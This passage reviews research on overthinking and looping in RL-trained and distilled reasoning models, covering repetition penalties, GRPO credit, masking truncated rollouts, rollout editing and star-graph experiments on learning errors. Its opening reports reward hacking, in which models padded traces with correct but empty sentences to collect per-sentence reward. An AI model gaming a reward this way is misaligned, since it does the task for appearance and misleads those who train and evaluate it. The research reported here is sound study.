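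Nie and colleagues report a different kind of reward hacking that also produced padding. They trained small reasoning models to answer questions about a given text, and rewarded each sentence of the trace that the text supported. The models learned to pad their traces with sentences that were correct but added nothing. The per-sentence reward caused this, rather than a repetition penalty.

### Penalizing legitimate checks

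A repetition penalty can also penalize text that it shouldn't. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems using Python code. For each problem, they generated 32 rollouts and trained on 16, favouring cleaner rollouts among the correct ones. In an early version, they also made correct rollouts with repeated n-grams less likely to be chosen.

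This filter harmed the model's reasoning scores and average response length. Shang and colleagues found that many of the rollouts it flagged were hard to classify. For example, a model might run two similar pieces of code with different inputs to verify a result, which is good practice, but the filter often counted this as repetition. They dropped the filter and based the reward on the final answer alone, counting cut-off rollouts as failures. They give no figures for this experiment, so it is unclear how much harm the filter did.

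In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) train a model to be concise by rewarding correct answers that are shorter than any it has previously given to the same problem. In one experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, they added a penalty to the reward equal to the share of a response's tokens that belong to repeated three-token runs.

| Benchmark | Without the n-gram penalty | With the n-gram penalty |
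|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.08%, 661 tokens | 73.57%, 404 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 81.05%, 2,978 tokens | 73.05%, 2,782 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 26.56%, 8,171 tokens | 17.71%, 6,996 tokens |

Accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points. Shorter responses probably don't explain all of the drop, since accuracy on MATH-500 fell 8 points while responses became only 7% shorter. Huang and colleagues suspect the penalty was too strong, and suggest longer n-grams and a smaller weight.

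The invented passages support that suggestion. In the varied one, the phrase "so 4ab is right" accounts for 12 of the 34 words, which gives the passage a score of 0.35 by this measure. Huang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 1, the same as the reward for a correct answer, so three different checks with the same closing phrase would reduce that reward by about a third. Such phrases are common in mathematical writing. The experiment shows that accuracy fell, but it doesn't show that this happened because the model had stopped making useful checks.

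Other detectors are more selective. *MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on open models for mathematics, describes a reward penalty equal to the share of the output that lies inside a detected loop. The penalty is larger when the loop begins earlier, and an output with no loop receives none. Training the 7-billion-parameter model was more stable with the penalty than without it, judging by scores on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The developers had removed a standard term that keeps a model close to its starting point, which made collapse into repetitive output more likely than usual and gave the penalty more to prevent.

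*NPG-Muse* (2025), which describes models trained on hard graph problems, uses an even stricter test for repetition. A response loses a point only if a string of at least 20 characters occurs five times in a row. The developers chose this setting to avoid punishing valid reasoning.

These results are compatible because a penalty on repeated short phrases can apply to ordinary mathematical writing, while one that requires an actual loop doesn't apply to most of it. But the stricter penalty would miss both invented passages and a semantic loop of any length.

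### Compression and sentence similarity

At each step, Ginart and colleagues' Lempel-Ziv penalty compares the last 32 tokens with the 512 tokens before them and looks for the longest match. It then calculates roughly how many extra bits a compression program would need to store each candidate for the next token:

- If the candidate does not appear in the window, the cost is log₂ of the vocabulary size, about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.
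- If it last appeared δ tokens back but would not continue the match, the cost is log₂ δ.
- If it would continue a match of length l that lies d tokens back, the cost is log₂(1 + (d − l − 1) / (ld)) − 1, which approaches −1 for long matches.

The method multiplies this number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's score. A token new to the window gains about 2.55 points, while one that would continue a long repeat loses about 0.15. The difference multiplies the odds of the new token relative to the repeated one by about 15. A common word that does not continue a match gets a smaller bonus than a new word, but unlike under the frequency penalty, its score does not keep falling as the trace gets longer.

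Almost every word of the second and third sentences in the verbatim passage would continue a match, while only the closing phrases would in the varied passage. The Lempel-Ziv penalty would therefore discourage the verbatim checks and mostly leave the varied ones alone. That is desirable if the varied checks are useful, but it doesn't help if they belong to a semantic loop. The penalty also misses verbatim repetition outside its window. A check repeated word for word after 600 tokens counts as new text, so a model could repeat it dozens of times in a 20,000-token trace without being penalized.

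Ginart and colleagues measured repetition rates with a GPT-4o judge and a search for any string that occurred at least 20 times, which would mostly detect textual loops. Their repetition penalty slows a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%, but it can interfere when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" 100 times.

After their models learned to pad their output with correct sentences, Nie and colleagues added a reward penalty based on sentence similarity. The method compares each new sentence with earlier ones by meaning, much as Fan and colleagues compared steps, and finds the closest match. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the new sentence is correct, the method treats it as redundant. The penalty is 0.2 the first time a trace returns to a given earlier sentence and grows by 0.2 with each further return. A correct sentence normally earns 1 point, so by the fifth return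 it earns nothing. This penalty alone can't reduce a correct sentence's reward below zero.

This method can catch a reworded sentence that shares no three-word run with the original. It would probably still miss the varied passage, because a sentence about factors and a sentence about b being zero describe different things, even though both confirm 4ab. It compares single sentences, so it could also miss an argument that the model repeats over a whole paragraph with the steps divided differently. If each new version resembles the previous version more than the original, the method treats it as a return to a different sentence, so the deduction stays at 0.2 instead of growing.

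Sentence similarity can also produce false positives. A test with a = 3 and a test with a = 5 may differ by only a few numbers, much like the pairs of tool calls that Shang and colleagues wanted to keep. Nie and colleagues rejected a simpler design that compared each sentence with all similar earlier ones, because in long traces it might repeatedly penalize related but useful steps. A detector that used the model's internal states might avoid some of these problems, and LoopBench provides evidence that such states can reveal a semantic loop.

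In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the similarity penalty helped only a little. Removing it from the full method lowered the average answer score from 62.28 to 61.12, while removing the n-gram penalty lowered it to 54.65 and left the model prone to textual loops. The n-gram penalty may have mattered more because textual loops were the more serious problem. The prompt and the response were also capped at 2,048 tokens each during training, so the results show little about semantic loops that develop over tens of thousands of tokens.

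## Qwen3-4B: how rewarding only the final answer reinforces redundant checking

The basic training recipe rewards only a correct answer in the right format, without a repetition penalty. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied this recipe to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose during training, but so did the amount of checking the model did after it had found the answer.

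### Checking before and after the answer

Wei and colleagues find where a trace first reaches the correct answer by splitting the trace into sentences. After each sentence, a program extracts a candidate answer from the text so far and compares it with the known solution. The researchers then count the words associated with checking before and after the first match.

Both counts rose during training. More checking before the boundary can be useful, as one of the paper's examples shows. The problem asks how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. Early in training, the model worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but didn't convert this into minutes. Later, it noticed that the question asked for minutes and answered 204. Later still, it answered 204, verified it, and gave the same answer again.

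Some checking after the boundary is also reasonable because the model, unlike the program, has no answer key and can't be sure its number is right. So it can't easily learn to check only until the boundary.

Wei and colleagues also compared rollouts of the same problem by how often each one repeated its final answer after first giving it. Successful rollouts repeated theirs more often, though only slightly at the start of training. When a model fails, it has often wavered between several answers, which leaves less time to repeat the one it ends on, so the difference may not mean that success goes with needless checking. The comparison also leaves out rollouts without a final answer, which include most of the traces that loop until they reach the token limit.

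### Equal credit for every token

The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many developers of open reasoning models use. It samples a group of rollouts for each problem and gives each one an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with the rest of the group:

> Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. The table shows an invented group of four rollouts, with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The mean and standard deviation of their rewards are both 0.5.

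| Rollout | Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the answer at token 600 and soon stops | 700 | 1 | +1 |
| Finds the answer at token 600 and keeps checking | 3,000 | 1 | +1 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1,500 | 0 | −1 |
| Reaches the limit without answering | 8,000 | 0 | −1 |

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout. In the 3,000-token rollout, the 2,400 tokens of checking after the answer get the same credit as the 600 tokens that led to it.

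Training also lowers the probability of any checking in failed rollouts, so checking increases only if it appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones. Wei and colleagues think the slight imbalance at the start of training sets off a feedback loop, in which more checking in successful rollouts leads to more checking overall. Their counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit one in which the model learns to check because checking helps, and then does it too often.

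When every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards are equal and GRPO sets all the advantages to zero, so nothing discourages long traces on easy problems. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) proposes cutting short any rollout in such a group that is far longer than the others, then grading it again. If the cut removes the answer from one of eight correct rollouts, that rollout's advantage becomes −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

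The original version of GRPO also weakens the penalty on each token of a long loop, because it averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. In the table, each token of the 8,000-token failure would count less than a fifth as much as each token of the 1,500-token one. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, and that this averaging penalized them too weakly. DAPO instead gives every token in the group equal weight.

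### Editing the rollouts

Wei and colleagues propose dynamic rollout editing, which removes the late checking from rollouts and trains the model to prefer the shorter versions. Starting at the boundary, the method tries a "Final Answer" cue after each successive sentence until the model gives the correct answer and ends its reasoning. It then discards the original trace after that point and has the model write a new final response. If the cue never works, or the new response is wrong, the method uses an unedited copy.

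An accepted edit scores 1, an unedited rollout with a correct answer scores 0, and any rollout without a correct answer scores −1. Suppose the 8,000-token rollout in the table had found the answer before it began to loop. The method could edit that rollout and both correct ones, but not the wrong one. With four originals and four counterparts, the mean score is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The edited versions get an advantage of +1.15, the correct originals get 0, and the failures get −1.15. The 3,000-token rollout loses the credit it had under ordinary GRPO, and the model also trains on a version of the looping trace that stops in time.

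Wei and colleagues edit failed rollouts that had reached the right answer partway through, but they don't report how many of these hit the token limit.

An original and its edited version share all the text up to the cut. If the original gets a negative advantage, training would also lower the probability of the sound reasoning they share, so the method leaves the original's copy of the shared text out of the update. Without this exclusion, the model shortened its reasoning before the boundary and later became less accurate. The researchers also loosened GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, because the model would rarely write the edited endings itself.

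They tested the method on three other Qwen3 models, all of which could already reason at length. The table gives averages over three years of AIME problems, a science benchmark and a programming benchmark. The length-penalty baseline rewards correct rollouts for being shorter than others in their group.

| Model | No further training | GRPO | GRPO with length penalty | Rollout editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
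| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.82%, 17,407 tokens | 71.51%, 16,739 tokens | 70.47%, 17,051 tokens | 72.25%, 12,545 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.62%, 13,609 tokens | 63.15%, 13,365 tokens | 62.58%, 13,030 tokens | 63.86%, 10,572 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.76%, 14,572 tokens | 78.66%, 13,238 tokens | 79.12%, 13,710 tokens | 79.78%, 10,979 tokens |

Rollout editing shortened the reasoning by 22% to 28% and kept accuracy within one point of the original model. Most of the reduction came after the boundary. The reduction was smaller on programming problems, at 8% to 17%, probably because all the training problems were mathematical. The length comparison somewhat favours rollout editing, because the researchers chose its checkpoint by how short the traces were but normally took the other methods' checkpoints after 100 steps.

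Ordinary GRPO made all three models' reasoning slightly shorter, so the algorithm does not inevitably cause the growth in checking that Wei and colleagues saw in Qwen3-4B-Base. Truncation rates are not reported for any of the models, so the averages can't show how many of the saved tokens, if any, came from traces that used to run on without an answer.

### A theorem about rewards that ignore length

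In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that any reward that depends only on the answer leads to overthinking, whatever the algorithm, model or data.

The researchers took correct traces from four models, including R1 and QwQ-32B, cut them off after each step in turn, and had the model answer from there. On average, the model could still answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and benchmark. In one R1 trace about the domain of log x², the first of 86 steps was enough. The other 85 steps repeatedly derived the same result and considered whether the logarithm was natural or base 10.

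A model that can answer after one step might not have needed a trace at all, so the figures partly reflect how easy the problems were. When GPT-4o mini read the shortened traces instead, the redundant share was 31% to 60%. The measurements also cover only correct traces, so they don't show how often a model fails to answer.

The theorem uses a simple model of reasoning. A problem requires K successful advances. At each step, the model can try to advance, which succeeds with probability p; do something idle, such as recheck old work; or stop and answer. The reward is 1 if it has made at least K advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes

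> J = P(correct) − λ E[T]

where E[T] is the expected number of steps and λ is a price per step. Rewarding only the answer means setting λ to zero. The theorem states that in this case no strategy with a finite expected length is optimal.

The proof starts with any strategy of finite expected length. Such a strategy makes a finite number of attempts to advance, and there is always some chance that they all fail. A strategy that continues until it has K successes is certain to succeed eventually, so its expected reward is higher.

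But the better strategy in this proof is a counterexample to the theorem. A model that tries to advance until it has K successes and then stops will always succeed, and it needs a finite number of attempts on average, K/p. The proof wrongly assumes that the number of attempts is independent of whether they succeed, but this strategy stops because K attempts have succeeded.

A weaker result does hold when the model can't tell whether an advance has succeeded. It then has to decide beforehand how many attempts to make, and one more attempt always improves its chances. The table compares the cases where the model can and can't tell, for K = 2 and p = 0.5, counting the final stop as a step.

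| Strategy | Expected steps | Value with λ = 0 | Value with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two successes | 5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Get two successes, idle for 20 steps, then stop | 25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Stop after 9 attempts, without knowing the results | 10 | 0.9805 | 0.8805 |
| Stop after 16 attempts, without knowing the results | 17 | 0.9997 | 0.8297 |

Without a penalty per step, idling doesn't change the reward for a model that can detect success, while a model that can't detect it always gains by continuing. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, idling lowers the reward, and a model that can't detect success does best with nine attempts. Real models are presumably somewhere in between, since they can often judge whether a solution is right, but not reliably. A reward without a length term therefore permits redundant checking, and encourages it when the model is unsure.

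### Excess length or endless loops

Even the weaker result doesn't predict that a model will loop until truncation. Zhai and colleagues' reward gives no points to a trace that fails to stop before a limit, but their theoretical model has no limit, and they mention the context window only as the reason real traces are finite. With a limit of 20 steps, the table's strategy of idling for 20 steps would never finish and would earn nothing. A model that couldn't recognize success would do best to use almost the whole budget and then answer.

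An outcome reward gives 0 to both a wrong answer and a truncated trace. On problems the model can't solve, it therefore gives the model no incentive to give up and answer unless its guess has some chance of being right.

When the model can solve many of the problems, a tight limit works much like a price on length. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) writes expected accuracy on a problem as a product:

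> accuracy = share of rollouts that finish × accuracy of those that finish

The Skywork developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token limit. At first, about 40% of rollouts reached the limit. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy rose mainly because more rollouts finished, while the accuracy of finished rollouts fell. In later tests with a 32,000-token limit, average response length on AIME 2024 had dropped from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and accuracy was about the same. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) also found that plain GRPO with a short limit made traces much shorter without any reward for brevity, although training became unstable.

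A limit does not always have this effect. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for only the final answer, its traces grew past the 16,000-token window and accuracy collapsed. Traces that exceeded the window received no reward, so the incentive to keep trying can't explain why they grew past it. The cause must be either how the model learned from its rewards or the tendencies it already had.

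### Masking or punishing truncated rollouts

Developers disagree about whether training should punish truncated rollouts. *DAPO* argues that giving them a low reward penalizes sound reasoning just for being long, which may give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. It therefore tests masking, which leaves truncated rollouts out of the update. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

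Although theirs is the best-known case for masking, they later added a penalty on long rollouts. It starts at 16,384 tokens and gradually reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1 point, so one that takes 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% with this change.

Shang and colleagues, who had also tried and dropped an n-gram filter, found no benefit from masking truncated rollouts when they trained rStar2-Agent. Masking increased the share of rollouts that reached the length limit. Many of these were repetitive, and the researchers suspect that the model kept repeating itself because it received no negative feedback. They instead kept truncated rollouts and treated them as failures, which they found reduced repetition. When the share of truncated rollouts spiked, it came back down within a few steps. They call the reward for these rollouts negative,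 but it is 0, which produces a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group succeeds.

Treating truncated rollouts as failures can discourage semantic loops as well as textual ones, because the program only has to detect that the answer is missing. But like a single deduction for repetition, this also discourages any good reasoning that came before the loop. One way to avoid this is to assign credit separately to each segment of a trace.

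The size of the token limit explains part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report from Nvidia, compares masking and punishment at four limits. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of rollouts initially reached the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, punishment worked better, scoring 71.4% against masking's 70.2% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% against 45.1% on a programming benchmark. This would make sense if a tight limit cuts off a lot of sound reasoning, while most rollouts that reach a generous limit are stuck. But the Skywork developers found no lasting benefit from masking even at 8,000 tokens, so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

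The effect of masking also depends on when developers remove truncated rollouts. The Skywork team tried removing them before calculating the advantages, and removing them afterwards. In the earlier group of four, removing the truncated rollout beforehand leaves rewards of 1, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. These add up to zero, so training has no general tendency to favour finishing. Removing it afterwards leaves the finished rollouts with their original advantages of +1, +1 and −1, and this positive total favours finishing. In the Skywork experiment, removing truncated rollouts beforehand made truncation more common, even as the finished answers became more accurate.

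In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. If training leaves truncated rollouts out of the updates to both the model and an ideal critic, it maximizes accuracy among finished rollouts, regardless of how many finish. A model that finishes 20% of its rollouts and gets 80% of those right scores higher on this measure than one that finishes 90% and gets 60% right, although the first solves 16% of problems and the second solves 54%. When they trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on programming problems, almost all rollouts eventually reached the 32,768-token limit. Letting the critic learn from truncated rollouts made training more stable, but not completely stable.

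Results from other settings mostly count against full masking. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that when software engineering agents were trained with masking, the reward fell until training collapsed. This contradicts the findings of an earlier project, DeepSWE. *VL Norm* (2025) tested a small model on number puzzles and found that masking produced the longest responses and a gradual penalty the shortest, but neither improved performance.

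For programming models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, mask only a random share of the truncated rollouts whose last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. Training was more stable than with full masking or none, and final performance was higher. But the test for repetition is very narrow. If it requires an exact match, it misses even a textual loop whose length does not divide evenly into 128 tokens. A semantic loop would nearly always be treated as unfinished work, so some of the rollouts stuck in one would go unpenalized.

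## Open models on competition mathematics: model size, temperature and looping

Rewards can explain why checking grows during reinforcement learning, but many small reasoning models learned their long traces by distillation alone. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) measured how often nine open reasoning models fall into textual loops on the same problems, and investigated why distilled models loop more than their teachers.

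### Loop rates under greedy decoding

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no decoding penalty. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. The table gives the looping rates at temperature zero under this test and a stricter version of it.

| Model | Same 30-gram at least 20 times | At least 60 times |
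|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B distilled from R1 | 76% | 72% |
| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 49% | 41% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 37% | 22% |
| Llama 8B distilled from R1 | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

The larger Qwen and OpenThinker3 models looped less than the smaller ones. The OpenThinker3 models are distilled from QwQ-32B, and the smaller one looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Because QwQ-32B gave its students few loops to copy, Pipis and colleagues conclude that much of the looping comes from what the students failed to learn, which they call errors in learning.

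One weakness of the comparison is that OpenThinker3-1.5B is also about a twentieth of its teacher's size. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the two 7B students in the table have rates of 49% and 10%. They learned from different traces, which may matter as much as size. The ordering by size also held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. However, *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation with size or distillation on tasks chosen to provoke loops.

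The loop test is strict to avoid false alarms. When the researchers relaxed it to any 10-gram that appeared ten times, QwQ-32B's rate rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra responses they read were false alarms, such as one flagged for an algebraic expression that the model needed repeatedly. The test also detects only repeated text, so the share of traces that repeated the same reasoning was probably higher than the table shows.

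The number of responses makes the rates look more precise than they are. At temperature zero, the 20 responses to each problem differ only because of small numerical variations in the computation, so each rate is effectively based on 60 problems rather than 1,200 independent attempts. QwQ-32B's 4% is equivalent to two or three problems.

### Hard problems, easy problems and Phi-4

For each model, Pipis and colleagues selected the five hardest and five easiest problems, based on the model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8. They report that at temperature zero, models looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones. Every family looped more on the hard problems except Microsoft's Phi-4, in which both reasoning models looped more on the easy ones.

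The Phi-4 models often found the answer, began to present it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems. This is a different difficulty from being unable to find the next step. Unlike the others in the study, these models learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini, which the researchers offer only as a possible explanation for the looping.

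Phi-4-reasoning-plus is Phi-4-reasoning after a short phase of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The two models looped at nearly the same rate, 45% and 43%, so this phase neither caused the looping nor eliminated it. A short phase in one model family is not much evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

Conventional models from the same families looped less. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct barely looped, even though the researchers required only ten repeats to count a loop in conventional models, whose outputs are shorter. Reasoning traces contain far more restating and backtracking, so a student model trained on them has more of both to imitate. This fits the earlier finding by Li, Lan and colleagues that language models repeat themselves more when their training text is repetitive.

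### Two traces from a small model

Pipis and colleagues closely examine two traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B, both produced under greedy decoding on AIME 2025 problems. In the first problem, the letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs. The two letters in each pair are written in alphabetical order to form a word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

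The model correctly set up the number of possible pairings, which is 10,395. The hard step is to see that, for the last word to contain G, no two letters from H to L can form a pair, because their word would come after any word containing G. The rest is short. G begins the last word in 1,800 pairings and the last word is FG in another 120, so the probability is 1,920/10,395, or 128/693.

The model never took that step. It repeatedly explained, in slightly different words, that the letters of a pair go in alphabetical order. It then restated the question several times and returned to the order of the letters. Finally, the semantic loop turned into a textual one, with the model repeating sentences such as "the word is the two letters in alphabetical order" and never getting out. Pipis and colleagues call this behaviour risk aversion, meaning that the model keeps choosing an easy action that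 leads back to where it was over a harder one that would make progress.

The second problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly found that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit zero, which is not one of the allowed digits. The model identified the contradiction, went back to the divisibility rule, derived 18 again, and made the same mistake. It repeated this cycle five more times.

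The model got out of the loop by making a new mistake, which led it to look for sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all three sets, then kept rechecking them in the same few lines. By then, finishing the count would not have produced the right answer.

To compare the student with its teacher, the researchers cut the traces at three points and had both models continue from each one. They sampled 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures, and GPT-5 judged how many made progress.

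| Where the trace was cut | Student, 0.7 | Teacher, 0.7 | Student, 1.0 | Teacher, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters problem, start of the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Digits problem, first contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Digits problem, final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

They also ran five greedy continuations from each point. On the letters problem, the teacher escaped the loop every time, though some of its continuations missed a case and got the count wrong. The student looped every time. At the first contradiction, the teacher found the mistake at once and solved the problem. The student found it only after two or three more rounds, and got stuck again later.

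At the final loop of the digits problem, however, all five of the teacher's continuations got stuck in the student's loop. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports the same effect on a larger scale. When a teacher used greedy decoding to continue student traces cut 200 tokens after repetition began, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. A better model may be less likely to enter a loop, but under greedy decoding it often continues one that is already in its context.

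### A hard step beside an easy one

A student may avoid a step that its teacher usually takes because the step is hard to learn. Pipis and colleagues show this with a short calculation, their Proposition 3.1. Suppose that at some point in a trace the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and a cyclic action, such as restating a known fact, with probability 0.3. Which step is correct depends on the problem, and there are n equally common possibilities. The student can't tell them apart, so it has to use the same probabilities every time: q₀ for the cyclic action and q₁ to qₙ for the possible steps. Training then minimizes the average loss:

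> loss = −0.3 log q₀ − (0.7 / n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The multipliers in front of the logarithms add up to 1, and a loss of this form is lowest when each probability equals its multiplier. The student therefore learns a probability of 0.3 for the cyclic action and 0.7/n for each possible step. If n is 5, each step gets 0.14.

Greedy decoding now picks the cyclic action, because its probability of 0.3 is higher than the 0.14 for each of the five steps, even though the steps have a combined probability of 0.7. The action brings the student back to much the same point, where it makes the same choice again. With only two possible steps, each would get 0.35 and the student would move on, though half the time in the wrong direction. With these numbers, looping starts at three possible steps, when the probability of each falls to about 0.23.

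The argument is weaker for real text. Pipis and colleagues apply it to whole sentences, since the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But greedy decoding compares single tokens. If all five steps began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.7 and the model would write it. The calculation works best when the alternatives start with different tokens.

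### The star graph

The researchers tested the idea by training small Transformers to find their way through a star-shaped graph, a task where each step is a single token. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths lead from the root, each four steps long. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out a walk from start to goal.

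The root is the only node on the path with more than one way forward, so the choice there is the only hard one. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced star graphs for this purpose in 2024, had already shown that Transformers do not learn to make this choice through ordinary training.

In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would go straight to the goal. The trained model instead went back and forth between the start and the root before taking one of the paths, and its choice was right about as often as a random guess would be.

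When the paths were two steps long, a 12-layer model solved nearly every graph and didn't loop under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model returned from the root to the start about 10 times per walk and a 1-layer model about 53 times. These three models had the same training data and settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing the open models, which differ in many other ways. But the largest has only 85 million parameters, and the task is far simpler than competition mathematics.

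### Errors that persist between attempts

A second mechanism can produce loops even when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the task, the training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2, and the trained model gave its most-visited path about 0.21. But the model's small errors were correlated over time, so the path with the highest probability on one visit to the start usually had the highest probability on the next. Under greedy decoding, that small difference is enough to send the model down the same dead end repeatedly.

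Changing the training walks removed these loops. The researchers lowered the probability of any path the walk had already tried by 0.1 and divided the removed probability among the untried paths. The model then never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

The two mechanisms can also combine, as in a version with ten paths where the training walks take the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. After the student has tried one of those wrong paths and come back, it can recognize that path, because it appears earlier in the walk, but it still can't tell the other nine apart. It gives the familiar path its usual 0.125 and divides the remaining 0.875 among the other nine, about 0.097 each, so the path that just failed becomes the most likely single choice.

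Under greedy decoding, the model visited its most frequent path nearly 17 times per walk on average, whereas a perfect learner would have needed one visit. Pipis and colleagues compare this to the digits problem, where the student kept making the same mistake even though its teacher nearly always corrected it.

Once repetition begins, it makes further repetition more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. In both OpenThinker3 traces, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Duan and colleagues link the persistence of such loops to attention that concentrates on recent text. Pipis and colleagues suggest that models pick up the tendency to loop from repetitive passages in their training text. They reproduced it in the first version of the graph task by making one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. At a temperature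 of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from about 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

### What a higher temperature does

Decoding at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the earlier example, where a cyclic action has probability 0.3 and five possible steps have probability 0.14 each.

| Temperature | Chance of the cyclic action | Chance of the correct step | Average repeats before trying any step |
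|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | No limit |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 0.4 |

A moderate temperature is enough to end the loop, but it doesn't make the model better at choosing the correct step. At a temperature of 1, the model takes the correct step 14% of the time, compared with 70% for its teacher.

This is why traces can remain long even without loops. In one version of the star graph, the training walks sometimes explore. From the root, they take the correct path with probability 0.5, take a wrong one with probability 0.2, and return to the start with probability 0.3. A student that can't distinguish the paths again gives each of them 0.14. If it also ignores where it has already been, it reaches the goal only by trying paths until one works. At a temperature of 1, its walks should average 86.5 steps, compared with 23.5 for a perfect learner.

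Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap when the learning errors are large. When the errors are small, as with the model that gave its most likely path a probability of 0.21 instead of 0.2, a higher temperature works well, shortening the walks to about the length of those in the training data.

Looping also became less common in the open models as the temperature rose. This supports Qwen's advice to run QwQ-32B at a temperature of 0.6, although greedy decoding seldom made that model loop on these problems. The unnecessary length that remains in real traces is harder to measure, because nobody knows how long a perfect solution to an AIME problem would be.

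### Making traces easier to learn

If errors in learning cause the loops, the better remedy is to reduce those errors. Pipis and colleagues suggest finding where the student's loss is high in a teacher's traces and adding a brief hint there. In the letters problem, for example, a hint might explain why one would look at pairs from H to L. They also suggest ordering the training material better and designing new networks that more easily learn choices like the one at the root.

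These are proposals, and the researchers have not tested hints on a reasoning model. The closest they came was the altered walks in the second graph experiment, which worked by favouring untried paths rather than by explaining the hard choice. Their success also suggests distilling from traces that rarely return to a failed approach. That might have a drawback, since some returns are useful checks. Liquid AI's work on LFM2.5 gives a better idea of how removing loops affects benchmark scores.

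Reinforcement learning would not necessarily avoid the problem. It trains a model on the best of several attempts, which Pipis and colleagues compare to learning from a somewhat better version of itself. A step in those attempts can still be too hard for the model to learn reliably, which again makes the easy cyclic action relatively more likely.

### Returns to rejected steps

The 30-gram test can detect the loop in the digits problem only if the wording also repeats. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) looked for something closer to a semantic loop. They measured how many failed AIME 2025 traces from three Qwen models distilled from R1 repeatedly resumed from a step that the model had already rejected. The sampled traces used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens.

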